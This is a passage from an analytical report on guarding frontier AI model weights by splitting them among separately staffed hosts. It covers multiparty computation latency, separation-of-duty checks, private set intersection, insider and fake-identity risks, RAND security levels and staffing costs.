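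World then replaced both operators. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) quotes the announcement that neither World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity still takes part in the computation. The new operators are Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and groups at universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States. This was an improvement because the new operators do not share an owner and work under different legal systems.

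The announcement names four operators but does not explain how they divide the work of the audited protocol, which has three parties. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that Nethermind also stores the database. This would be harmless if Nethermind held only its own share, but not if it held everyone's.

The announcement as quoted also does not mention deletion of the old shares. World carried out the transition on secret-shared data, so it never had to reassemble the codes. But according to the audit, Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity ran two nodes before the change, enough to rebuild the codes of everyone enrolled up to then. The independence of the new operators does little to protect those people unless the old operators deleted their copies.

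World reports about 50 million comparisons a second for almost 7 million users. If one comparison covers one pair of codes, checking a new code against all users takes about 0.14 seconds, and would take two seconds with 100 million users. To limit this growth, World hired the engineering firm Inversed Tech to design a search that compares a new code with only a small part of the database. According to Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale*, the design does not depend on specialised hardware and is still being rolled out.

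### Why fast networks bring the machines together

World changed its operators but kept AWS as its cloud provider, and each party rents the same type of machine there. World has not published the region, so it is unclear whether the machines are in the same data centre, but they are probably close together. Least Authority noted that, according to the protocol's main research paper, the machines have to be in the same place to reach practical speeds.

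The reason is that the parties must exchange several rounds of messages to test whether the number of differing bits is below the limit without revealing that number. Each round uses the results of the one before, so the parties have to wait for the network every time.

The wait would be much worse for a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and needs the last token before it can start on the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 80 layers and that each layer requires ten rounds of messages, or 800 rounds per token. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, which gives these minimum waits, without any time for computing:

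| Distance between hosts | One round trip | Waiting time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | About 0.05 milliseconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 50 km | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 5,000 km | 50 milliseconds | 40 seconds |

Serving many users at once makes better use of the machines but doesn't shorten each user's wait. Hosts on different continents therefore look impractical for conversation, though they might suit work that can run overnight. Hosts 50 kilometres apart could still have separate buildings, landlords and guards, and would be slow but perhaps usable, especially if better protocols reduced the number of rounds.

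Iris matching tolerates the delay caused by distance better, because one round of messages can serve millions of comparisons. Twenty rounds across 5,000 kilometres would add only a second to a registration. The volume of data is probably the bigger obstacle. The 3,200 gigabits per second in the table is the capacity of each machine's connection, and World does not say how much of it the protocol uses. If the protocol used all of it, one second's traffic would take more than five minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line between two companies. Connections this fast normally exist only inside one provider's data centre, so the easiest way to get one is for all the parties to rent from the same provider.

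World's new search method makes fewer comparisons, so it should send less data. But it probably requires more rounds of waiting, because each comparison has to finish before the next stored code can be chosen.

The exposure notification system could use two separate cloud providers because no user was waiting for a result. Its servers exchanged signed files through cloud storage and could take a day to produce a total. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot, whose users wait for each reply, could be split between providers in the same way.

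Every party therefore uses AWS, and at the time of the audit its key storage service also held the private keys that decrypt the shares sent to each party. Least Authority considered that storage inadequate, and World had only partly fixed it by the final report. Cloud companies restrict what their technicians can do, so one dishonest employee would not necessarily obtain two shares. But the parties all rely on the same company to enforce those restrictions, and a court order or a break-in at that company could affect them all. The auditors recommended using several clouds and getting a separate audit of the deployment, which their own review did not cover.

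### Is a good reputation enough?

The operators mostly imply their case for trusting organisations instead of arguing it. World's announcement calls the new parties "independent, trusted organizations", and ISRG's annual report quotes Firefox's chief technology officer on Divvi Up's "unshakable integrity and reputation". The implied case is sensible. ISRG also runs Let's Encrypt, which serves 762 million websites, and would put that service at risk if anyone caught it pooling health data with a government agency. A university has little use for strangers' iris codes and a lot to lose. Organisations can also sign contracts and be sued, and outsiders can check four organisations more easily than their staff lists.

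Least Authority replied that even a trusted or legally bound operator can become malicious later, because someone may break into its systems. World's protocol, like *FuseFSS*, assumes semi-honest parties, and the auditors judged that a single party that breaks the rules could compromise it entirely. For example, a party might alter its share of a stored code, watch whether the match result changes, and learn a little each time. The smallest coalition could then be one administrator at the operator with the weakest security, even though the threshold is two.

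The auditors suggested either a protocol that stays secure when a party cheats or a technical way to force every party to run the right program. World said in 2025 that it was developing the second option using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove what software they are running. It also set up a governance board with outside experts to supervise updates and admit new operators. The board could catch a harmful update before it reached every party, if its members have the time and skill to examine the code.

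None of these measures limits which people have access. A technician at one of World's contractors could help two universities set up their machines without breaking any rule that World has published. Concern for reputation is a weak safeguard against this, because an employee who sells a share keeps the money while the employer bears most of the reputational damage. The temptation to sell also depends on what the shares protect. Few thieves would pay much for the number of COVID-19 warnings on somebody's phone, but a frontier model's weights could be worth far more than the cost of bribing one employee at each host.

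## Checking that no person spans two weight-share hosts

An owner of model weights who doesn't want to rely on the hosts' reputations can list everyone who can access each weight share and check whether anyone is on more than one list. A laptop can compare the lists for a handful of hosts in moments, but getting complete and accurate lists is much harder.

### A table of people and shares

Suppose that five hosts, A to E, hold one weight share each, and any three shares are enough to rebuild the weights. Ten people can reach a share. Nine of them each work for only one host. The tenth, Uri, works for a subcontractor that maintains the storage at both A and B.

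| Person | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | ✓ | | | | |
| Lars | ✓ | | | | |
| Mona | | ✓ | | | |
| Nils | | ✓ | | | |
| Olga | | | ✓ | | |
| Paul | | | ✓ | | |
| Rosa | | | | ✓ | |
| Sven | | | | ✓ | |
| Tara | | | | | ✓ |
| Uri | ✓ | ✓ | | | |

Uri and anyone from C, D or E can together reach three shares, which is enough to rebuild the weights, so an attacker needs only two people. If Uri worked only at A, the attacker would need three. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten people, five can rebuild the weights, and all five include Uri.

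Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. If Uri worked only at A, the chance that the corrupt people could together reach three shares would be about 7 in 100,000. With Uri at both A and B, it is about 54 in 100,000, nearly eight times as high.

Finding the smallest coalition is a version of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the shares, and each set contains the shares one person can reach. The only difference is that a coalition needs just enough shares to meet the threshold, not all of them.

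Counting the person who can reach the most shares, then whoever adds the most new ones, and so on, can overestimate how many people it takes to rebuild a key. Suppose a key needs all six of its shares. Vera can reach shares 1, 2, 3 and 4, Will can reach 1, 2 and 5, and Xenia can reach 3, 4 and 6. Starting with Vera means adding both Will and Xenia, for a total of three people, but Will and Xenia can reach all six shares without her. Any error from this method makes the key look safer than it is.

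### Policies for groups and rules for individuals

Access-control research calls this requirement a static separation-of-duty policy. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines such a policy as a set of permissions and a number k. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k people has all the permissions between them.

In their example, buying goods involves placing the order, checking the invoice, confirming the delivery and authorising payment. The company's policy is that these four steps must require at least three people. Alice belongs to the warehouse and finance departments, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob belongs to accounting and quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they have all four permissions, so the policy fails.

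A 3-of-5 scheme for model weights needs ten such policies, one for each group of three shares, and each policy must require three people. Uri breaks the three policies for groups that include both A and B (ABC, ABD and ABE).

Li and colleagues proved that checking such policies is coNP-complete in general, by showing that a fast method for doing so would also solve set cover quickly. Naming two people with too much access proves a violation at once, but no known method can always confirm quickly that there is none.

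This result is less of a problem for weight shares than it sounds, because the running time of a straightforward check grows exponentially only with k, the number of people the policy requires. With 40 people at each of five hosts and a threshold of three, a computer has to check only 19,900 pairs, which is trivial. It can also treat people with identical access as one person, and five shares allow only 31 different combinations of access. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) use the same idea in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, that a problem can be hard in general but manageable when one of its quantities is small.

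The owner can also avoid the group calculation by forbidding anyone from having access to more than one share. Collecting any three shares then takes three people. This rule is quick to check, and when a host hires someone, the owner only has to check the new person's row.

The ban has to refer to shares, not job titles. Li and colleagues studied rules that forbid one person to hold two conflicting roles, and found that whether such rules achieve their purpose depends on what each role allows. If the single role "storage contractor" includes access to both A and B, Uri can hold it without breaking a ban on holding two roles. A host should therefore repeat the check when a job's permissions change, even if nobody joins or leaves. Checking whether a set of role rules is adequate is coNP-complete, even in the simplest case Li and colleagues considered.

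A person can also get around the separation by holding two permissions at different times. Suppose Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling unfinished orders before removing the permission, or keeping a history, which is in effect what the payment card rules on past knowledge do. In the table above, a tick should stay until the hosts have replaced the shares, even if the person left years ago.

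### What a shared technician does to the protocol

Shared staff can also undermine the security proof for the hosts' computation on the shares. The proof usually limits how many hosts may be corrupt, but an attacker who recruits one person with access to two hosts may corrupt both. Cryptologists can describe such overlaps with an adversary structure, which *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* defines as all the groups of participants that may cheat together without breaking the protocol's security. With an ordinary threshold, these are all the groups up to a certain size. In general they can be any groups, as long as every subset of a tolerated group is also tolerated.

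Earlier protocols could tolerate cheating by fewer than half of the participants, or fewer than a third under stricter conditions. The cryptologists Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer extended these limits to cheating groups specified by membership rather than size. According to *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, their result replaces "fewer than half" with the condition that no two tolerated groups together include every participant, and "fewer than a third" with the condition that no three do.

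Suppose the owner wants protection against any two corrupt people. With separate staffs, two people control at most two hosts, so two pairs cover at most four of the five. But Uri and Olga together control A, B and C, and Rosa and Tara control D and E. These two pairs cover all five hosts, so the first condition fails.

The reason is easier to see in Shamir's scheme. With a threshold of three, each secret is the value at zero of a curve of degree 2. If the hosts multiply two secrets by each multiplying their own shares, the results lie on a curve of degree 4, which takes five points to determine, so five hosts are just enough. An owner who treats A and B as one host, because Uri can reach both, has only four points.

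Protection against one corrupt person is still possible with Uri in place, even under the stricter condition, because Uri, Olga and Rosa together cover only four of the five hosts, leaving out E. If another technician served both C and D, that technician, Uri and Tara would cover all five, and the stricter guarantee would fail against even one corrupt person.

These limits apply to protocols that stay secure however much computing power the attacker has. Protocols that rely on the difficulty of breaking encryption can tolerate more corrupt hosts, though usually any one host can then stop the computation. No protocol protects the weights once the attacker has three shares.

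### Enough people to keep the hosts running

The hosts could satisfy every separation-of-duty policy by giving nobody access to anything. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, by Li, Tripunitara and Wang, therefore formalises the opposite requirement, that enough people have access, which they first thought of after Hurricane Katrina. A resiliency policy sets how many people may be absent, how many separate teams must still be available, and how large each team may be. The members of each team must together hold all the permissions for the task.

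In the simplest case, the policy requires only one team, of any size. It holds if more people have each permission than could be absent. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even so, the researchers' program took only about 1.7 seconds to check whether 100 users with 10 permissions among them could still form six teams after any three absences.

In the example with five hosts, the owner can rebuild the weights as long as three hosts have somebody present. Any four people can be absent without preventing this, but the absence of all five people at C, D and E would prevent it. Taking Uri off B leaves that minimum at five, so the overlap provides no extra protection here. Running the model is more fragile, because the multiplication method above needs all five hosts. If Tara is ill, nobody can look after E, and a fault there stops the model. The owner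 should hire another person for E before considering a fourth person at A.

Resiliency and separation policies can contradict each other, as when one requires at least two people for a task and the other requires that one person can do it alone. Li and colleagues also studied a combined policy, under which a task must take at least a set number of people and must remain possible when a set number of staff are absent. An organisation with enough staff can always satisfy this policy if the task has at least as many permissions as the number of people required. The organisation gives each person one permission and assigns each permission to one more person than the number of absences it must tolerate. Five hosts need ten people if each must tolerate one absence, and fifteen if each must tolerate two.

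Allowing some overlap between roles reduces the number of staff needed. In the example of an office that issues funds, staff have to endorse a request, issue the cheque and log it. Nobody may do all three, and the work must be able to continue if one person is absent. Three people are enough if Alice can endorse and issue, Bob can endorse and log, and Carl can issue and log. If each employee may have only one permission, the office needs six.

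Bergé and colleagues describe this as a tension between protecting resources and keeping them available, and ask whether any assignment of people satisfies all the rules. Ten people and five shares allow 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, more than a quadrillion, which is too many to try one by one. A strict ban on overlap makes the problem easier because each person then goes to one host for which they are qualified. Standard methods for assigning staff can quickly find a solution or show that there is none.

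### Who could fill in the table

The owner needs names from five organisations that may not want to show one another their staff lists. A list of everyone who can reach a weight share would also help a thief choose whom to bribe.

A trusted auditor could collect all five lists and compare them. An auditor can ask for contracts and door records, establish whether two people called J. Smith are the same person, and notice that a maintenance company appears at two hosts. Auditors discovered during a visit to a data centre that the six Swiss Post technicians had access to all four voting components. But the auditor then has the complete list, so the owner has to protect the auditor's records almost as carefully as the hosts protect theirs.

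A cheaper check is a sworn list. A director at each host signs a statement that its list of people with access is complete, and everyone on the list signs that they have no access at another host. A false statement could lead to dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution, which probably deters people who would otherwise be careless about a second job, but signing does not reveal who is lying. An honest director may also be wrong about who has access. The NSA would have been wrong in 2013, because it did not know how many people had privileged access.

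The cryptographic option is private set intersection, which lets two hosts find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. In one common version, each host uses the same public method to turn every name into a number, then raises that number to a secret power. The hosts exchange the results, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power. The order of the two powers does not matter, so a name on both lists produces the same final number.

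In a small example, Uri and Lars are on A's list, and Uri and Mona are on B's. All results are remainders after division by 23. A's secret is to square a number, and B's is to raise it to the fourth power.

| List entry | Public number for the name | After the host's own secret | After the other host's secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lars, at A | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Uri, at A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mona, at B | 6 | 8 | 18 |
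| Uri, at B | 2 | 16 | 3 |

Only the number 3 appears for both hosts. Each host knows which of its own entries produced the 3, so both learn that Uri is on the other's list. A receives 8 for Mona but doesn't know B's secret power, so it cannot work back to her name. Real systems use numbers far too large for trial and error. Exchanging scrambled names without the secret powers would not protect the lists, because either host could scramble every name in a professional directory and look for matches.

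The method hides the lists but doesn't make them accurate. B could leave Uri off its list, or add a competitor's engineers to find out which of them work at A. Spelling differences can also hide a match, because "Uri Berg" and "U. Berg" produce different numbers. Passport or tax numbers work better, though some people have two passports. Five hosts need ten pairwise comparisons, which they must repeat as staff change.

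Combining audits with private set intersection would probably work best. A different auditor at each host checks that host's list against its access records and certifies it, and the hosts then compare the certified lists by private set intersection. Nobody sees all the names, and a host cannot easily add or remove one. The owner must pay five auditors and make sure they too are independent of one another.

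### Names that are on no list

Even a certified list may leave out the people who matter most. A payroll does not include Uri, because the subcontractor pays him. It also leaves out the manufacturer's engineer who replaces failed disks, the landlord's guard with a master key, and the software supplier who logs in remotely. A better list starts from the working accounts, badges and keys and identifies the person who uses each one. The check should fail if any account belongs to a company rather than a named person.

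Subcontractors can have their own subcontractors, and Uri's employer may send somebody else when he is on holiday. The simplest solution is to ban using the same maintenance company at two hosts. This is also easier to verify, because the owner can compare a few contracts instead of the names of everybody the company might send. But some equipment has only one qualified maintenance firm, and the owner then has to ask that firm to keep separate teams and to put its staff on the hosts' lists.

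Former employees disappear from payrolls and account records at about the time they become a risk, so each host has to keep their names for the comparison. Anyone who left host A before it started keeping these names will still be missing.

Relatives are harder to find. If Kim at A is married to Olga at C, each name appears on only one list, and both lists are correct. Together they can reach only two shares, but neither has to risk approaching a stranger to get the second, and they need to persuade only one more person. The owner can ask staff to declare close relatives at other hosts. An honest couple will probably do so, but the owner has no register of friendships, debts or affairs to check the answers against.

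### Workers under false names

Comparing identities works only if each person uses a single identity. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced charges involving more than 70 companies against 14 people in connection with North Korean IT workers who had obtained remote jobs at US companies. In the same announcement, the FBI reported two arrests, operations at more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas, and the seizure of about 187 devices.

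A laptop farm is a home where an accomplice keeps the computers that employers send to their supposed staff and installs remote-access software on them, so that a worker abroad appears to be logging in from the United States. According to the Justice Department, the workers in the indictment used stolen or fabricated documents between 2019 and July 2025 and earned about $3 million. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, adds that the jobs were in 17 states and that the department did not say whether the arrests were connected to the searches in Texas.

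Other cases show how far a few identities can go.

| Announced | Companies | Identities |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 300 | Stolen or borrowed from US citizens and residents |
| June 2025 | More than 100 | More than 80 US citizens |
| November 2025 | More than 136 | At least 18 Americans |
| October 2026 | More than 70 | Stolen or fabricated |

The first row comes from the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue for* (2024). The June 2025 figures come from Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*, and the November 2025 figures come from NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted*. The November figures suggest that the workers used some identities at several companies. If there were only 18 identities, each was used at more than seven companies on average. Comparing staff lists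 would catch such reuse, but the matching name would be the identity theft victim's.

The check would not catch one worker who uses a different stolen identity at each host. Identities are not hard to get, since the Justice Department says one of the five people who pleaded guilty in the November cases was a Ukrainian identity broker.

An accomplice who keeps laptops from several employers in a spare room, with remote-access software on each, may also be able to reach all those companies' networks without being on anyone's staff list. The Justice Department reports that the workers increasingly recruit American helpers and sometimes pass whole jobs to other foreigners. The employer then has a verified employee on its list while someone it has never heard of does the work.

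These figures do not show how likely a host is to hire such a person. The victims were mostly ordinary employers in fields such as health care, retail and manufacturing. Most of the workers probably wanted wages more than secrets, although the department says some also stole data and extorted their employers. A host holding a weight share could avoid most of the problem by not letting anyone administer the share remotely. It could meet new staff and check their documents in person, and require them to work on the premises.

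Biometric checks would help detect one person working at two hosts under different names. World's system compares iris codes while they are split into secret shares to see whether somebody has already registered, and hosts could in principle do the same with their staff. The check would produce a match even if the person had two genuine-looking passports. The hosts would have to collect and guard biometric data from every technician, which some employees would oppose and some privacy laws would restrict.

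Some people hold several jobs at once under their real names. In 2025, a number of US start-ups discovered that they had employed the same software engineer at overlapping times, which he admitted. They found out when one founder posted a public warning naming him and others recognised the name. This was an informal comparison of staff lists, and it worked because he had not hidden his identity. Private set intersection would have found the overlap earlier, without naming him publicly.

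### Which overlaps an owner can exclude

| Overlap | Best available check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person with named access at two hosts | Compare identity numbers taken from access records | Can exclude, if the records are complete |
| One maintenance company at two hosts | Compare contracts | Can exclude for known contractors |
| Someone who moved from one host to another | Keep past names, and replace shares at every host | Can exclude for moves after the records began |
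| One person under two names | Meet staff and compare biometric data | Can make unlikely |
| An employee who lets somebody else use their login | Require supervised work on the premises | Can make unlikely |
| Relatives, friends or creditors | Ask staff to declare them | Mostly cannot see |
| Two employees with the same secret paymaster | None that a host could run | Cannot see |

Comparing the records can exclude an overlap between hosts only if somebody has tested those records. With the consent of both directors, an owner could secretly arrange for one technician to have access at two hosts, then check whether the comparison finds the overlap. If it misses a technician who isn't hiding, it would probably also miss someone trying to conceal their access.

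Even a comparison that passed this test would miss a foreign intelligence service with one agent each at A, C and E. All three could have genuine names, clean records and no connection the hosts could discover. They would count as three people in the table, and the smallest coalition would correctly be three, but the service would already control all three.

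## Staffing separate weight-share hosts: present practice and cost

No leading AI developer has announced that it splits its weights among separately staffed hosts. The developers that describe their security keep complete copies of the weights and require more than one person to approve access. Anyone who gets past this dual control has the whole model, whereas a thief at one weight-share host would have only a useless part.

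### RAND's security levels

Developers often describe their security using the five levels that RAND defined after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker than the one before, and the first two are not designed to stop insiders.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on people |
|---|---|---|
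| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; at most 20 people can copy the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone |

At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each request to copy the full weights. Nobody may have a way to bypass the two-person approval of code, such as an emergency command that forces a change through.

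Requiring two approvals offers little protection if one hacker controls two employees' laptops. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving changes to the code that gives access to the weights, so that someone else has time to object.

Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

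None of the security levels requires disjoint custodians. SL3 and SL4 keep third parties away from the weights. That rule makes sense for complete copies, but it would need rewriting for separate hosts, because each host is a third party. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes encryption, role-based access, badges and guards, but not two-person control or split custody.

### What the developers do

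Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls access to the weights of its Claude models. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second party has to approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. This makes it harder for a thief to reach the weights through one stolen account.

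However, the standard these measures were meant to satisfy excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The second approver may well stop such people, but Anthropic did not claim to be protected against them.

Partners that run Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval of access. They don't have to keep their staff separate from other partners' staff. Separating staff would achieve little if each partner has a complete copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

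The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the company's earlier aims. It recommends that developers of AI systems that can automate or dramatically speed up research reach roughly SL4 and be able to restrain even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

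Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap reported in October 2026 that the company had built prototypes of its main workflows on systems cut off from outside networks, mostly to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on corresponding physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also added a goal for physical security because it is building more data centres of its own. The public version of the roadmap omits some details of Anthropic's protections, so the company could have arrangements that outsiders don't know about.

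OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several parties must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels, with stricter levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Both concern control within one company.

### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who lead the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of rules for SL5, the highest security level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The task force is a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but this does not imply their endorsement.

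The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level, the custodians, may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and a custodian must escort anyone else, including a supplier's technician. Two authorised people must always be present. At least one custodian must also help authorise any operation on the weights. Companies would re-vet custodians every 13 months and restrict what they do after leaving.

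These rules would suit a weight-share host well, but the draft does not provide for splitting the weights. Each "weight enclave", the isolated system that works directly with the weights, must be inside a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, and the draft does not forbid one custodian from serving two of them.

The draft reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who authorise actions together, because new pairs have had less time to start colluding. Rotation is useful within a host but would be harmful across hosts, because a custodian moved from host A to host B would gain access to a second share.

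Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a leading intelligence service, and do not say whether governments would have to help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about protecting research know-how at the highest levels. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is already building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies.

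### Joint custody by several states

Proposals for shared control go further than anything the developers have announced. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes a model that runs only if everyone who holds a share of it agrees. Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI chips could require digital approval from several parties before doing especially risky work, like the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

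If the parties are states, it matters a great deal whether they divide a key or the weights themselves. Suppose three governments each hold part of the key that decrypts a stored model. No government can start the model alone, but once they unlock it, the complete weights are in one data centre, where staff may be able to copy them. Joint custody of the key therefore protects the model mainly while it is switched off.

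If each government holds a weight share instead, the weights stay divided while the model runs. Each government needs its own data centre and staff to run it day and night. The staffs would have different employers and vetting agencies, which is probably as much separation as anyone could arrange. But each government can order its entire staff to hand over a share, so two governments that agree to cheat can defeat a threshold of two. If the model needs every host to run, any one government can also shut it down.

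Britain and the United States shared control of this kind between 1959 and 1963, when a nuclear launch of the American Thor missiles in Britain required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key. That arrangement only had to prevent a launch that either country opposed, whereas weight-share hosts would have to cooperate on every word the model writes.

### Sixty people for three hosts

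The following estimate is for a hypothetical design with three hosts and a threshold of two. Each host has one team that can touch the machines and another that can log in to them, as at Swiss Post. Two people from each team are always on duty.

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,760 of them after holidays, training and sickness. Filling one post day and night therefore takes five people. Keeping two people present at all times takes ten, two such teams take 20, and three hosts with two teams each take 60.

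| Change to the design | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Employees work 1,600 hours a year | 66 |
| Each eight-hour shift overlaps the next by half an hour | 66 |
| Both of these changes | 72 |
| Administrators work only in office hours | 39 |
| One person on duty per team instead of two | 30 |
| Five hosts instead of three | 100 |

Sixty people is close to the minimum for this design. A team of ten provides 17,600 hours a year and must cover 17,520, which leaves 80 to spare. If one person is ill for two weeks longer than expected, that margin is gone. An eleventh person in each team would bring the total to 66.

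The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median annual wage in May 2024 at about $97,000 for system administrators and $73,000 for network support specialists, a reasonable stand-in for data-centre technicians. Benefits make up roughly 30% of US employers' labour costs, so an administrator costs about $139,000 a year, a technician about $104,000, and all 60 people about $7.3 million. If specialists trusted with a frontier model cost $400,000 each, the total would be $24 million.

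A single host under the same two-person rules would need 20 people, so splitting the weights adds 40 people and about $4.9 million a year at median wages. These figures exclude managers, vetting, auditors and buildings. The cost would be small for a company that spends billions on computing, but much larger than the amount ICANN probably spends on flying in outsiders for the DNSSEC root key.

Computing on shares is likely to cost far more than the staff. In 2024 the best encrypted methods made a model run about a hundred times slower. If a developer compensated by using a hundred times as many machines, a service that now uses $10 million of computing a year would need about $1 billion. The 60 people would then make up less than 1% of the total cost. Better protocols would reduce the computing cost but not the number of people needed on shift.

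### What the extra staff would buy

If it takes both people on duty to copy a share, an attacker has to corrupt four people, two at each of two hosts. Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, enough to offer each of the four $250 million. The attacker's main difficulty would therefore be finding four willing people without approaching an honest one who reports the approach, rather than raising the money.

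Each host must also be reasonably secure for splitting the weights to make theft less likely. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of stealing each host's share.

| Chance of success at one host | Any two of three shares | All three shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |

If an attacker has more than a 50% chance of compromising each host, requiring shares from two of three hosts is worse than keeping the whole model at one equally secure host, because the attacker can fail at one of the three and still get the model.

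The experts RAND consulted estimated a more than 80% chance that one of the most capable states could gain access by bribing or persuading somebody, and a 60 to 80% chance for leading state-backed groups. These are rough averages for an arbitrary target, which might not have two-person rules or extensive vetting. Still, an owner who has to choose should probably secure each host before paying for another.

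Raising the threshold to three would help against theft, but it would require different and probably slower protocols and a separately split backup.

### Sealed machines and failing servers

Each host could seal its machines and open them only on a fixed date, with several witnesses, more like a key ceremony, instead of staffing the machine rooms continuously. Whether this is practical depends on how often the servers break.

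Meta researchers reported in 2025 that hardware and other infrastructure problems interrupted work 6.5 times per thousand server-days on one of the company's two AI research clusters and 2.3 times on the other. Meta's 2024 figures for training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, work out to about 3.8 interruptions per thousand server-days. Not every interruption needs a technician, since a restart or software fix is often enough.

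A host with 100 servers would have between 85 and 237 interruptions a year at the rates for the two research clusters. If a quarter of the interruptions needed hands-on repair, which is only a guess, someone would have to open the machines every six to 17 days. If the machines were opened monthly instead, about five servers would break between visits on average at the higher rate. Ten spare servers would be enough in about 99 months out of 100, provided the failures were independent. A faulty switch or cooling unit could disable many servers at once, so the host would also need spare switches and cooling units.

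Sealing the machines might reduce the staff for three hosts from 60 people to 27, saving about $4 million a year at the average cost above. Each host might need five guards to keep one on duty outside the enclosure, and four part-time custodians for the openings. The guards could not open the enclosure themselves. The hosts would have to buy 30 spare servers in total and accept that some faults would last for weeks.

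The host would also have to stop administrators from logging in between openings, or the seal would protect only against people in the room. For SL5, RAND recommends developing a similar tamperproof device, like an HSM, that can run or adjust a model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no existing example in 2024. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the built-in protections of commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks, so security on current hardware would still depend on the enclosure and its witnesses.

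Software updates could be a bigger problem than repairs. If the hosts update the model's software every week, they have to either open the machines each time or accept updates over a network connection, which a lock on the enclosure can't protect.

### Separate staffs at TikTok and AWS

Two large companies have built separate staffs for reasons other than holding weight shares. One is TikTok, which in 2022 set up a unit called US Data Security to keep American users' data away from employees of its Chinese parent, ByteDance. By March 2023 the unit had about 1,500 employees, and TikTok put its spending on the wider project at about $1.5 billion.

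The unit did much more than guard servers, so its cost is not directly comparable. Still, it suggests that separation requires more than the 60 people. A separate organisation needs its own engineers, managers, lawyers and personnel department, because shared staff could reach the data or pressure the people who can.

Although the unit was separate on the organisation chart, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that managers sometimes told its staff to share data with colleagues elsewhere in the company, including at ByteDance, without going through official channels. Congress passed a law that April requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese ownership took over the US operation in January 2026.

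TikTok's staff had an everyday reason to break the rules, because people on both sides worked on the same product. Staff at weight-share hosts would have less reason to exchange shares, but when they are all trying to fix the same fault, someone may well suggest sending a colleague a copy of a crashed server's memory, which could contain part of a share.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, as part of a planned investment of €7.8 billion by 2040. Residents of the European Union operate it under local management. AWS designed it to keep running if it loses contact with the company's other regions, and the cloud's staff have access to a copy of the source code for that purpose.

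AWS has therefore shown that a company can run nearly the same cloud service with two separate operating staffs. A host in the European cloud would have different administrators from one in an ordinary AWS region. But Amazon owns both clouds and develops their software, so a malicious update or an order from the parent company might still reach both hosts. The European cloud is also too new to show how well the separation holds during a long outage.

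### Repairs, specialists and changes of job

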